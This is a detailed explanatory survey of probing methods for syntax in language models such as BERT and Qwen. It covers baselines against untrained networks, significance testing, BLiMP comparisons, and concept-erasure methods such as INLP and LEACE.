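Unlike ordinary information, usable information can grow as a network processes its input. For example, a vector might hold two numbers, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, with the label being whether they are the same. The vector determines the label, so it holds one bit of ordinary information about the label. But a linear probe can only guess, so the usable information is zero. If the network's next layer adds the product of the two numbers as a third number, a linear probe can read the label directly. Usable information rises to one bit, while ordinary information stays at one bit. Alain and Bengio saw a similar improvement in ResNet-50,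 where linear probes' error fell from layer to layer.

In 2021 Hewitt, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built on this idea with conditional probing, which measures usable information beyond a baseline. A researcher can give the probe a word's fixed vector along with its hidden state, and count only the improvement over a probe given the fixed vector alone. The result then excludes part-of-speech information already available from the word itself.

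Pimentel and colleagues' argument is correct, and it means that merely saying a model "contains" syntactic information is almost uninformative. But most researchers want to know what training changed, and measuring usable information can answer that. The answer depends on the chosen family of probes, however, and no theorem identifies the right one. Linear probes are popular partly because they are simple, but the model's own later layers are not linear. A probe score is therefore best understood as a measure of how easily a particular kind of probe, trained on a particular amount of data, can predict the property. Hewitt's 2019 post had already described the hypothesis behind probing in roughly these terms.

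### Neighboring words

Even when information is easy to extract, it may not be the information the researcher had in mind. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) repeated Zhang and Bowman's neighboring-word test on BERT. A small probe had to pick the correct neighboring word from a vocabulary of 8,282, using a single hidden state.

| Word to predict | Best accuracy (%) | Best layer |
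|---|---|---|
| The next word | 62.3 | 3 |
| The previous word | 51.2 | 2 |
| A word two positions away | 24.2 | 6 |
| A word three positions away | 14.7 | 5 |

Accuracy was only 6% to 12% on BERT's word vectors, which contain no context. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose a "context-only hypothesis" that a probe might use only the identity of the neighboring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that the usual baselines cannot rule it out. Random tags test only whether a probe can memorize single words. An untrained network also mixes in the context, but a trained one may just compress the same context into a more useful form.

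A word's immediate neighbors are easiest to decode in layers 2 and 3, and more distant words in layers 5 and 6. This supports the suspicion that BERT's apparent pipeline order comes partly from how far away the useful words are for each task.

Zhang and Bowman found that untrained LSTMs are better than trained ones at identifying neighboring words but worse at tagging, which seems to contradict the hypothesis that probes rely on neighboring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann partly answer this by suggesting that a probe may not need the exact neighbor. Knowing that the previous word was something like "the" or "a" is almost as good for predicting a noun. But grouping "the" with "a" is already a step toward a part of speech, so the hypothesis becomes hard to distinguish from the claim it was meant to challenge. It is most convincing for tasks that depend on nearby words.

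A second experiment shows that results from small training sets can also mislead. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to name dependency relations and found that, with up to 1,024 examples, probes on BERT's word vectors did better than probes on its sixth layer. If BERT encodes syntax, the sixth-layer probes should have needed fewer examples. They think a probe first learns the simplest cases, such as the link between "the" and its noun, which it can memorize most easily from the word vectors.

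The length of the vectors also affected the results. ELMo's word vectors have 512 numbers, while vectors from its other layers have 1,024. When the researchers joined each word vector to a copy of itself, which doubled its length without adding information, the doubled vectors outperformed layer 1 with up to 2,048 training examples. Code lengths also depend on performance with small samples, so researchers who compare them should use vectors of the same length.

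### Test items that also occur in training

Some of an untrained network's success comes from flaws in the datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 edge probing datasets and found many test items that also appear in the training data, always with the same label. If "Google" is labeled an organization every time it occurs in training, a probe can memorize that label and reuse it in the test set. They removed all such items and tested linear probes on the rest, using BERT and a version of BERT with random weights.

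| Dataset | Items removed (%) | BERT on the rest (%) | Random BERT on the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (OntoNotes) | 98.1 | 81.6 | 17.4 |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 32.1 | 67.8 | 44.5 |
| Type of dependency relation (English Web Treebank) | 38.0 | 69.4 | 32.6 |
| Whether two words have a link (English Web Treebank) | 42.4 | 66.5 | 62.7 |
| Difficult pronouns (DPR) | 29.0 | 48.4 | 49.7 |

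On parts of speech, removing these items lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15% of its original value and random BERT's by 72%. The random network had scored well mostly because the test was easy to pass by memorization. But the two networks differ much less on whether words are linked, and BERT has no advantage on the pronouns.

The gap on parts of speech combines what BERT has learned about words with what it has learned about using context. The remaining 2% of items are either new words or words that had several tags in training. The random BERT's word vectors are also random, so they contain no clue to a new word's category, while BERT's trained vectors may. Voita and Titov avoided this problem by keeping ELMo's trained word vectors in their untrained network.

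Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that ordinary accuracy is often good enough once the data are clean, and question whether description-length probes are needed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that the minimum description length principle was originally a way to choose between classes of models for one dataset, whereas probing uses one class of probe to compare two sets of hidden states. Ray Choudhury and Kalra add that for a simple probe and a large dataset, the probe's own code length depends only on its number of weights and the number of examples, so it is the same for both sets of hidden states. But the total code length also includes how well the probe fits the labels, which does depend on the hidden states. Their objection is stronger as practical advice to fix the test set first. Fixing it removes repeated items, but not other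 clues, such as the word meanings that Maudslay and Cotterell tried to remove with nonsense words.

### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the people's emotions. The researchers had run a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for the number, as was common at the time, and some came out positive by chance.

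*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested a BERT model with random weights on 300 film reviews. Some directions in the model's hidden states correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The paper acknowledges that a standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The harder cases are those where a probe on a trained model clearly beats chance but does no better than the same probe on a random network.

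The remedy it proposes is a significance test. Researchers run the whole analysis on the trained model and on $B$ random networks, and calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained model's score, $\hat{p}$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Getting a value below the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 20 random networks, because the lowest possible value with 20 is 1/21.

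The paper compared linear probes on every layer of BERT-base with probes on 100 random networks. For sentiment, the probes on every BERT layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random networks. These results do not show that the layers without a significant advantage lack the information. The samples were only 1,000 reviews for sentiment and 500 sentences for parts of speech, and the sentiment probes' advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might give a different result. The paper also notes that much of the part-of-speech information is already in the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers.

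Other baselines include randomizing only some layers, which tests what those layers add, and probing a partly trained version of the model, which shows when in training a property becomes decodable. The paper also suggests rotating the hidden states at random. A linear probe can rotate its weights to match, so this makes no difference to it, but the rotation is a useful check on claims about single neurons.

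*The Dead Salmons* attributes many of these failures to the fact that incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements equally well. Kunz and Kuhlmann's hypothesis is an example, because a probe that uses grammatical categories and one that uses neighboring words could have the same accuracy. Running more random networks would make the estimate more precise without showing which explanation is right. To decide, researchers need a test for which the two explanations predict different results.

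### Running the probe in reverse

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (EMNLP 2026) propose a way to separate properties that usually occur together in *Beyond Decodability*. Their encoding probe uses linear regression to predict a hidden state from a list of properties, whereas an ordinary probe predicts a property from a hidden state. The encoding probe's error is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation between hidden states that the prediction misses. To measure what a group of properties contributes, they leave it out, refit the regression and see how much the error rises.

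These invented figures show how this works.

| Properties in the regression | Unexplained variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Words and syntax | 60 |
| Words only | 64 |
| Syntax only | 75 |
| Neither | 100 |

Leaving syntax out of the encoding probe raises its error by 4 points, and leaving out the words raises it by 15. Leaving out both raises it by 40, so 21 points come from variation that either syntax or the words could explain. An ordinary probe for syntax could use all of that shared variation, but the encoding probe attributes to syntax only the 4 points that the words cannot explain.

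Shen and colleagues applied this to BERT-base and to models of speech. They represented the words with fixed word vectors and used an automatic parser to get the syntax. In every layer of BERT, the error rose when they left out either the words or the syntax, and it rose more without the words. They conclude that a model's syntactic information is not just a by-product of its information about words.

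This conclusion slightly overstates what the experiment showed. The syntactic properties included each word's position and the length of the sentence, which are not really syntax, and BERT receives position as part of its input. The word vectors described only the word itself, so some of the variation attributed to syntax could come from the neighboring words. The result therefore counts against the idea that probes rely only on word identity, but it does not rule out the context-only hypothesis.

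The comparison between words and syntax is weaker still, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, because a group of properties can seem more important just because it is represented by more numbers. The word vectors had 100 numbers each, and in a test on a speech model, cutting them to 25 reduced their contribution to about 57% of its original size. The researchers trust comparisons of the same group across models more than comparisons between groups.

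An ordinary probe and an encoding probe can give very different results. In a speech model trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from the last layers, but leaving out the sounds barely raised the encoding probe's error. Inflection in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B is similarly easy to decode from a small share of the variation. The sounds could still matter to the speech model, because the variance a signal explains may have little to do with whether the model uses it.

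### Checks for a probing result

Before interpreting a probe's score, researchers should:

- run the same probe on an untrained network of the same design, and report whether its word vectors are also random;
- compare the score with what the probe achieves from fixed word vectors and, where possible, from the neighboring words;
- report accuracy on a control task, or the code length, for more than one size of probe;
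- remove test items that the probe could answer from memory;
- repeat the experiment with different random seeds and enough untrained networks to judge whether the difference is significant;
- name the kind of probe and the amount of training data in the conclusion itself.

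## Does a high probe score predict how the model behaves?

A high probe score is weak evidence that a model will handle grammar well in its output, even if the probe did not succeed by memorizing. It is a better guide to how well a system trained from the model will perform a task close to the probe's own, such as parsing.

### A property that cannot help

Researchers have often probed for properties that seem useful for a model's task and treated a high score as a sign that the model relies on them. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this reasoning by making a property useless to models that learned to judge whether one sentence implies another. From the inference dataset MultiNLI, they selected only pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Because tense never varies in these pairs, it cannot help a model choose an answer. They built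 two more datasets the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

They trained several sentence encoders on each dataset, and trained matching encoders on ordinary MultiNLI samples of the same size. They then froze the encoders and trained probes on sentences in which the property did vary. The table gives probe accuracy for a BiLSTM that averages its hidden states; guessing would score 50%.

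| Property | Encoder trained on ordinary data (%) | Encoder trained with the property held constant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across all the encoders, holding the property constant lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.6 points.

Much of the information came from word vectors that existed before the encoders learned inference. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors, the BiLSTM's probe score on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance, and they report that encoders that start with random vectors also encode properties their task does not require. In an experiment with artificial data, models even encoded a property that was random noise relative to the task.

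A high probe score therefore does not imply that the model's task required the property. A model trained on ordinary data might still use tense, but the probe score can't show whether it does. The control was imperfect. The automatic labels used to select the sentences agreed with the probing labels in only 88% to 89% of cases, so some sentences with the wrong tense or number probably got in. A model trained only on singular subjects can also benefit from recognizing plural nouns elsewhere in the sentence. Neither problem seems likely to explain why the scores hardly changed. However, the study did not include transformers.

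### Minimal pairs as evidence of behavior

To find out whether probe scores predict behavior, researchers need a separate measure of behavior. For grammar, they usually use minimal pairs. BLiMP, a widely used English benchmark, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, covering 13 grammatical phenomena. One pair is "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with the ungrammatical "donates." A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

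To score a sentence with a GPT-type model, researchers add up the log probabilities it assigns to each token given the tokens before it. With a BERT-type model, they hide each token in turn and add up the log probabilities the model assigns to the hidden tokens. Neither method involves further training, so the test cannot teach the model the task. The result also doesn't depend on whether the model understands a question about grammar.

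The two sentences share nearly all their words, so most effects of length, topic and word frequency cancel out. Without such pairing, probability is a poor measure of grammaticality. For example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, but it is probably more likely than a long, correct sentence with an unusual meaning.

A model can also pass a minimal pair by using a shortcut, such as matching the verb to the nearest noun. This works when a sentence has only one noun before the verb, but it fails in the example with "waiter", where the nearest noun has the wrong number. High BLiMP accuracy is good evidence that a model prefers the correct form, but only carefully chosen pairs show what kind of rule it follows.

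### A comparison of 32 models

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, asked whether models with higher probe scores also do better on BLiMP. They tested 32 models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Of these, 21 predict the next token, as GPT does, 7 are related to BERT, and 4 belong to the T5 family, which combines both designs. The researchers trained three linear probes for syntax:

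- **Structural probe:** predicts tree distances and is scored by UUAS.
- **Orthogonal probe:** predicts the same distances, but can only rotate the hidden states and rescale each direction, which makes it less prone to memorizing training trees.
- **Head-word probe:** chooses each word's head and is scored by UAS, so it must also get the direction of each link right.

The probes were trained on newspaper sentences with trees from an automatic parser. Each word's initial vector was subtracted from its hidden state to reduce the influence of word meaning. The layer used for each model was the one where the probe did best on newspaper text.

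A model with better vectors in general might do well on both probing and BLiMP for reasons other than syntax. The researchers therefore trained a control probe on a task that does not require a parse. The probe predicts how far apart two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors.

They then fitted a straight line with one data point per model,

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \varepsilon,$$

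where $y$ is accuracy on BLiMP, $x$ is the probe's score on BLiMP's grammatical sentences, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. These are the results for the whole benchmark.

| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
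| Control, on the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

For the structural probe, BLiMP accuracy is about 1.3 points higher for every 10 points of UUAS, and the probe score accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy (adjusted R²). None of the syntax probes gave a statistically significant fit; only the control probe did, and its slope was very small.

Agarwal and colleagues also analyzed each of the 13 phenomena separately and corrected for the number of tests. The structural and orthogonal probes predicted accuracy on only one phenomenon, anaphor agreement, as in "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself." They distrust this result because models already scored between about 93% and 100% on those pairs and the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular forms about as well. On subject–verb agreement, where a parse should be especially useful,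 the structural probe's slope was slightly negative and not significant.

An average over all links could hide a relationship that depends on one of them, so the researchers checked whether the structural probe found the critical link in four difficult sets of pairs. Examples are the link between "prints" and "aggravate" in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina," and between "who" and "disliked" in "Marcus had remembered who some lady disliked." They then counted how often the results matched, either because the probe found the link and the model passed the pair or because both failed. In three of the four sets, the match rate was 40% to 60% for most models.

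We would expect about this much agreement if the two were unrelated. If a probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model passes 60% of pairs, they would match by chance in $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$, or 52%, of cases.

Finally, Agarwal and colleagues compared each model's UUAS on the pairs it passed with its UUAS on the pairs it failed. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models with a significantly higher UUAS on the pairs they passed. They conclude that tests such as BLiMP, rather than probes, should be the standard for judging a model's syntactic competence.

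### How much the null result rules out

The comparison between models could have missed a moderate relationship. Most models scored between roughly 65% and 80% UUAS on BLiMP sentences and between roughly 78% and 86% accuracy, and a correlation is harder to detect when scores are close together. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. With 32 independent models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.57, but the real uncertainty is larger because many of the models come from the same families. A sample that included much weaker models might show a clearer correlation, though that correlation could reflect that better models do better at everything.

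Comparing models is also different from explaining one model. Suppose that ten models all encode the subject of a verb equally well and all use it to choose the verb form, but differ in how well they know rare words. Their probe scores would be the same and could not predict which model does best on BLiMP, even though every model uses what the probe detects. Only an intervention on a particular model can show whether it uses what a probe detects, so Agarwal and colleagues go too far when they argue that their negative finding preempts that question.

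The test of critical links is harder to dismiss because it compares sentences within each model. But errors in the probe can also cause a mismatch. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes often produce the wrong parse when a sentence contains a distracting noun, and two of the four sets include such nouns by design.

In GPT-type models, the probe also uses a hidden state from after the decision. The model chooses between "donate" and "donates" from its hidden state at "waiter," before it has processed the verb. The probe looks for the link between "guests" and "donate" using the hidden state at "donate." It could find the link even if the model had not identified the subject before choosing the verb form, or miss it even if the model had. A better test would check whether the hidden state at "waiter" encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

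These objections limit what we can conclude about the models from the study, but UUAS is still an unreliable way to tell which of two good models handles English grammar better.

### Choosing a model to build a parser

Probe scores are more useful for predicting how well a model will work as the basis of a parser. In *Sort by Structure*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) looked for a way to choose such a model with little computation. Their probe combines a structural probe with a second linear map that predicts each word's relation to its head, so it produces a complete labeled tree. They applied it to 46 model-language pairs across nine languages. For each pair, they also trained a full parser, adjusting all the model's weights, and compared its labeled attachment score with the probe's.

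The two rankings had a weighted Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.58, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means they are opposite. The probability that the probe picks the better of two models is $(\tau + 1)/2$, or 79%. Some of the agreement may come from differences between languages, because the probe also predicted which languages are hard to parse. The probe trains in minutes, while the parser takes hours.

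The main exception was RemBERT, a multilingual model. Its probe scores were consistently low, but it produced the best parser for four of the nine languages. With RemBERT excluded, the model with the higher probe score produced the better parser 89% of the time. To check whether the linear probe had missed information in the hidden states, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained a full nonlinear parser on the frozen models. On English, RemBERT scored 56, compared with 74 for multilingual BERT and 70 for XLM-R, another multilingual model. RemBERT's low probe scores therefore correctly indicated that its existing hidden states were less useful for parsing, but they could not predict how much those states would improve when training changed the model's weights.

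This success is consistent with the BLiMP study. A parser trained on a model's hidden states needs the same kind of information as the probe, and it learns from labeled trees. A model that predicts text isn't trained on labeled trees and may not need a dependency tree.

### A benchmark made of probes

In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues used probes on a much larger scale to compare models' knowledge of English. They first reviewed 274 probing studies and found that only three models had been tested on more than a fifth of the tasks. They then built a benchmark of 208 datasets covering word forms, syntax, meaning, reasoning and discourse, and tested 59 models on it. They trained linear probes on each model's last layer, with five random seeds. The results varied little between seeds, and probes scored much lower on random labels, with an average selectivity of 0.31.

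Larger models generally did better, but model design mattered too. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, BERT-type models won 52% of their comparisons with other models, while GPT-type models won 21%. A probe identified the parts of speech of very common words less consistently in Llama 2, even with 70 billion parameters, than in BERT. Waldis and colleagues say this is because GPT-type models cannot use later words.

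Such a ranking helps in deciding which model's vectors to use for labeling words. It would be misleading as a ranking of how well the models write or understand English, because a GPT-type model can still combine a word with later ones when it processes those later words. Using the last layer also affects the ranking, since many models encode grammatical information more clearly in their middle layers.

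Waldis and colleagues found that probe results only partly agreed with tests based on the models' answers. Probe results for reasoning correlated with model rankings on tasks that require reasoning, but prompting models directly about linguistic phenomena gave unreliable results. After instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, the average share of comparisons won rose by 10% for word forms and 5% for syntax but fell by 3% for meaning. This is evidence that the tuning changes what is easy to decode, though the effects varied widely between models.

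### A probe for grammaticality

A probe can also detect a distinction that the model's probabilities reflect poorly. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to tell ordinary sentences from corrupted ones. They corrupted 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books by inserting up to five random words, deleting up to five words or shuffling five neighboring words. Deletion turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his , Nelly?" The probe received only the hidden state at the end of each sentence.

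They then tested the probe on sentences that linguists and other researchers had labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The errors in these sentences are subtler than those in the training data, so the probe has to generalize to do well. For comparison, they also scored each sentence by its average log probability per token.

They reported the share of minimal pairs ranked correctly and the AUC, which is the chance that a random grammatical sentence gets a higher score than a random ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the models with the highest and lowest probe accuracy on BLiMP pairs. CoLA and SyntaxGym are other collections of labeled sentences.

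| Test | Gemma-2-9B: probability | Gemma-2-9B: probe | OLMo-3-7B: probability | OLMo-3-7B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, pairs | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.80–0.81 |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.71–0.72 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.62–0.65 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.74–0.76 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.49–0.54 | 0.67–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.55–0.60 |

The probe's advantage over probability is clearest for unpaired sentences, where probability is least suitable. On minimal pairs, probability beat the probe on anaphor agreement and ellipsis (leaving out repeated words) in all six models. For OLMo-3-7B, it was better on 7 of the 12 phenomena that Wang and colleagues list. The English-trained probe mostly matched or beat probability in six other languages, but probability did better on Dutch minimal pairs in all four models tested.

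The results reverse for plausibility. In pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle," both sentences are grammatical, and probability was substantially better than the probe at identifying the more plausible one. The probe's scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with probability (about 0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and test), so the probe does not simply measure how likely a sentence is.

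The probe had one advantage in this comparison because it learned from labeled examples of damaged text, which were not used to compute the probabilities. Its success shows that the hidden states contain information about grammaticality that the probability of the whole sentence does not capture.

### Who leaves when John promises Mary to leave?

A more direct comparison tests the probe and the model on the same question about the same sentence. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) did this in *Encoded but Not Decoded* with sentences such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave." They wrote 48 items, 24 of each type, in English, Chinese and German. As in Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme's sentences, choosing the nearest noun as the subject of "leave" works only with "told."

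They tested each model's behavior by asking it who leaves or having it choose between two paraphrases, then comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. They trained linear probes to predict the right person from the hidden states of the two nouns, the verb or some combination of these. They also applied the model's output layer to the hidden states at earlier layers to see which name the model would favor if it stopped there.

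In all seven models, the best probe was at least as accurate as the best output-layer reading, which was at least as high as the model's average behavioral accuracy. For Qwen3-14B Instruct, the best probe scored 1.000 and the other two measures both scored 0.792. That model's behavior varied greatly with the test format.

| Test of Qwen3-14B Instruct | "Told" type | "Promised" type |
|---|---|---|
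| Question | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| Paraphrase | 0.958 | 0.583 |
| Choice of answer, averaged over both orders | 0.896 | 0.938 |
| Choice of label, averaged over both orders | 0.917 | 0.958 |
| Contrastive scoring | 0.917 | 0.500 |
| Best probe | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Lu and colleagues emphasize the gap between 0.583 and 1.000 on the harder paraphrase items. They argue that the model encodes the right answer but falls back on the nearest noun when it responds. But the same model got nearly all the "promised" items right in the two tests that balance the order of the options, which weakens this argument. They rule out order effects using results from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, whose accuracy stayed low with balanced options. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gap may reflect the format of the paraphrase test more than a general failure to use the information. Contrastive scoring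 still gave 0.500, so the model does not succeed in every format.

Having only 24 items adds to the uncertainty. A score of 0.583 means 14 correct answers, with a simple 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.76. The probe's perfect score is the best from about 200 combinations of layer and word position, and the researchers chose it after seeing the results. With so many attempts on so few items, the best score will tend to be too high.

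A check with held-out verbs supports the probe result for the largest model, Qwen3-14B Instruct. If a probe has learned only that "promised" goes with the first noun, it should fail on verbs missing from its training data. A probe on the second noun and the verb scored 0.986 on ordinary held-out items and 0.972 on items with new verbs. Accuracy on both stayed above 0.9 from layer 12 to layer 25, so the result does not depend on choosing one particular layer.

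The probes for the smaller models failed this check. In Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, the probe's accuracy on "promised" items fell from 0.903 to 0.472 with new verbs. This casts doubt on the largest gap in the paper, between the probe's 0.903 and the model's 0.250 on questions. The probe had apparently learned which verbs go with which answer, so its 0.903 is poor evidence that the model had identified who leaves.

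The researchers also tried to change the small model's answers by pushing its hidden states in the direction the probe had learned, but no answer changed in the intended way. Since the probe had mostly learned about particular verbs, the failure is weak evidence about how the model represents the person who leaves. Replacing whole hidden states with those from a matching sentence did affect the answers. In both instruction-tuned models tested this way, the effect on "promised" questions was strongest about ten layers after the one where the probe did best.

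## What happens when the encoded structure is removed or altered?

When researchers remove or alter information about parts of speech, grammatical number or clause boundaries in BERT's hidden states, the model's word predictions change in ways that fit English grammar. The size of the change depends on the layer and the method. The best-known early method also did a lot of damage unrelated to the targeted property.

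An intervention can show whether a model uses the information a probe decodes. Researchers run the model up to some layer, change a hidden state, and run the remaining layers on the result. They might change the vector for "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" and check whether the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is." The words, the weights and the other hidden states at that layer stay the same, so any difference in the output comes from the change. Most methods rely on probes again to find the part of the vector that holds the property.

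### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a widely used method for removing a property, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Suppose a linear probe decides whether a noun is plural from the sign of $w^\top h$. This score depends only on how far the hidden state $h$ extends in the direction $w$. Subtracting that part of $h$ leaves the probe with nothing to go on:

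$$P = I - \frac{w w^\top}{\lVert w \rVert^2}, \qquad w^\top P h = w^\top h - \frac{(w^\top w)(w^\top h)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = 0.$$

The vectors that score zero form the probe's nullspace, and $P$ moves each hidden state to the nearest point in it. Here is one step with made-up two-dimensional hidden states and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1.

| Word | Hidden state | Score | After projection | New score |
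|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| key | (1, −2) | −1 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |

The old probe can no longer tell the two words apart, but their vectors are still at different points on a line, so a new probe might. INLP therefore trains another linear classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction, and repeats until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. In this example, a second round would turn both vectors into (0, 0), erasing all the other information they contained. BERT's hidden states have 768 numbers, so they can go through more rounds before everything is erased, but a classifier for $k$ labels has $k$ rows of weights, so each round can remove up to $k$ directions.

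Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on gender in fixed word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still got 85.0%, so the information was still there in nonlinear form.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which of six properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed each property from BERT-base's last layer and measured how often the model still produced the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the version of the experiment reported below, BERT could see the word it had to produce, and its accuracy was 94% before any removal.

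| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property (%) | Word accuracy without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
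| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The clearest result is for coarse parts of speech such as "noun" and "verb." Removing this information lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. The result for dependency relations is much weaker evidence, because the test removed 738 directions from a 768-number vector, and removing almost any 738 would ruin it. Phrase boundaries can be decoded, but removing them did not lower accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process them in earlier layers.

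Probe accuracy was a poor predictor of these effects. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and word accuracy after removal was about 0.09 (p = 0.87). With only six properties, a correlation would have to be close to 0.9 to be significant, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But named entities had the highest probe score, and removing them reduced word accuracy far less than removing parts of speech did.

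The researchers repeated the experiment with the word hidden from BERT, as it was in training. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3% when they removed coarse parts of speech, but only to 54.6% when they removed random directions instead. Removing dependency relations lowered accuracy to 4.7%, but so did removing random directions, so that comparison shows nothing about dependency relations.

Removing part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy on hidden determiners from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. The model predicted "rotate" in place of "and" and "final" in place of "a." Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. We would expect this if BERT uses part of speech to decide that a gap needs a function word.

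Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from one layer at a time. When the word was visible, removing coarse parts of speech lowered performance most at layer 11, by 41 points. Probes locate part-of-speech tagging in BERT's early layers, so the layer where a property is easiest to decode need not be the one where the model depends on it most. When the word was hidden, removal had the largest effect at layers 3 and 12.

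### Removing only what is necessary

INLP can remove hundreds of directions because each one comes from a trained classifier that finds only part of the difference between labels. Mean projection removes a single direction, the difference between the average hidden states for each label. For grammatical number, this is the average for plural nouns minus the average for singular nouns. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), one mean projection reduced linear classifiers' ability to predict gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

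Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why averages are enough. Let $\mu_z$ be the mean hidden state for label $z$ and $\mu$ the mean of all hidden states. For any linear classifier and any convex loss $\mathcal{L}$, such as the usual cross-entropy,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(Wh + b,\, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(W\mu_z + b,\, z)\big].$$

The right-hand side replaces each hidden state with the mean for its label, which can't raise a convex loss. If all the label means are equal, the right-hand side becomes the loss of a classifier that gives the same answer every time, so no linear classifier can have a lower loss than the best constant answer. They also proved that if the means differ, some linear classifier can do better.

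LEACE is the smallest edit that makes the means equal:

$$r(h) = h - A^{+} P A\,(h - \mu).$$

$A$ rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ selects the directions that correlate with the labels, and $A^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. This edit changes the hidden states less, in mean squared distance, than any other linear edit that gives the guarantee, with or without an added constant. LEACE removed 17 directions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and classifiers could still do better than guessing the most common tag.

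The guarantee covers only a classifier's loss, not its accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance when the two classes have equal means. Suppose four plural nouns have the values −3, 1, 1 and 1 in some direction, and four singular nouns all have 0. Both means are 0, so a classifier trained with cross-entropy would learn a weight of zero, but a cutoff at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight nouns correctly.

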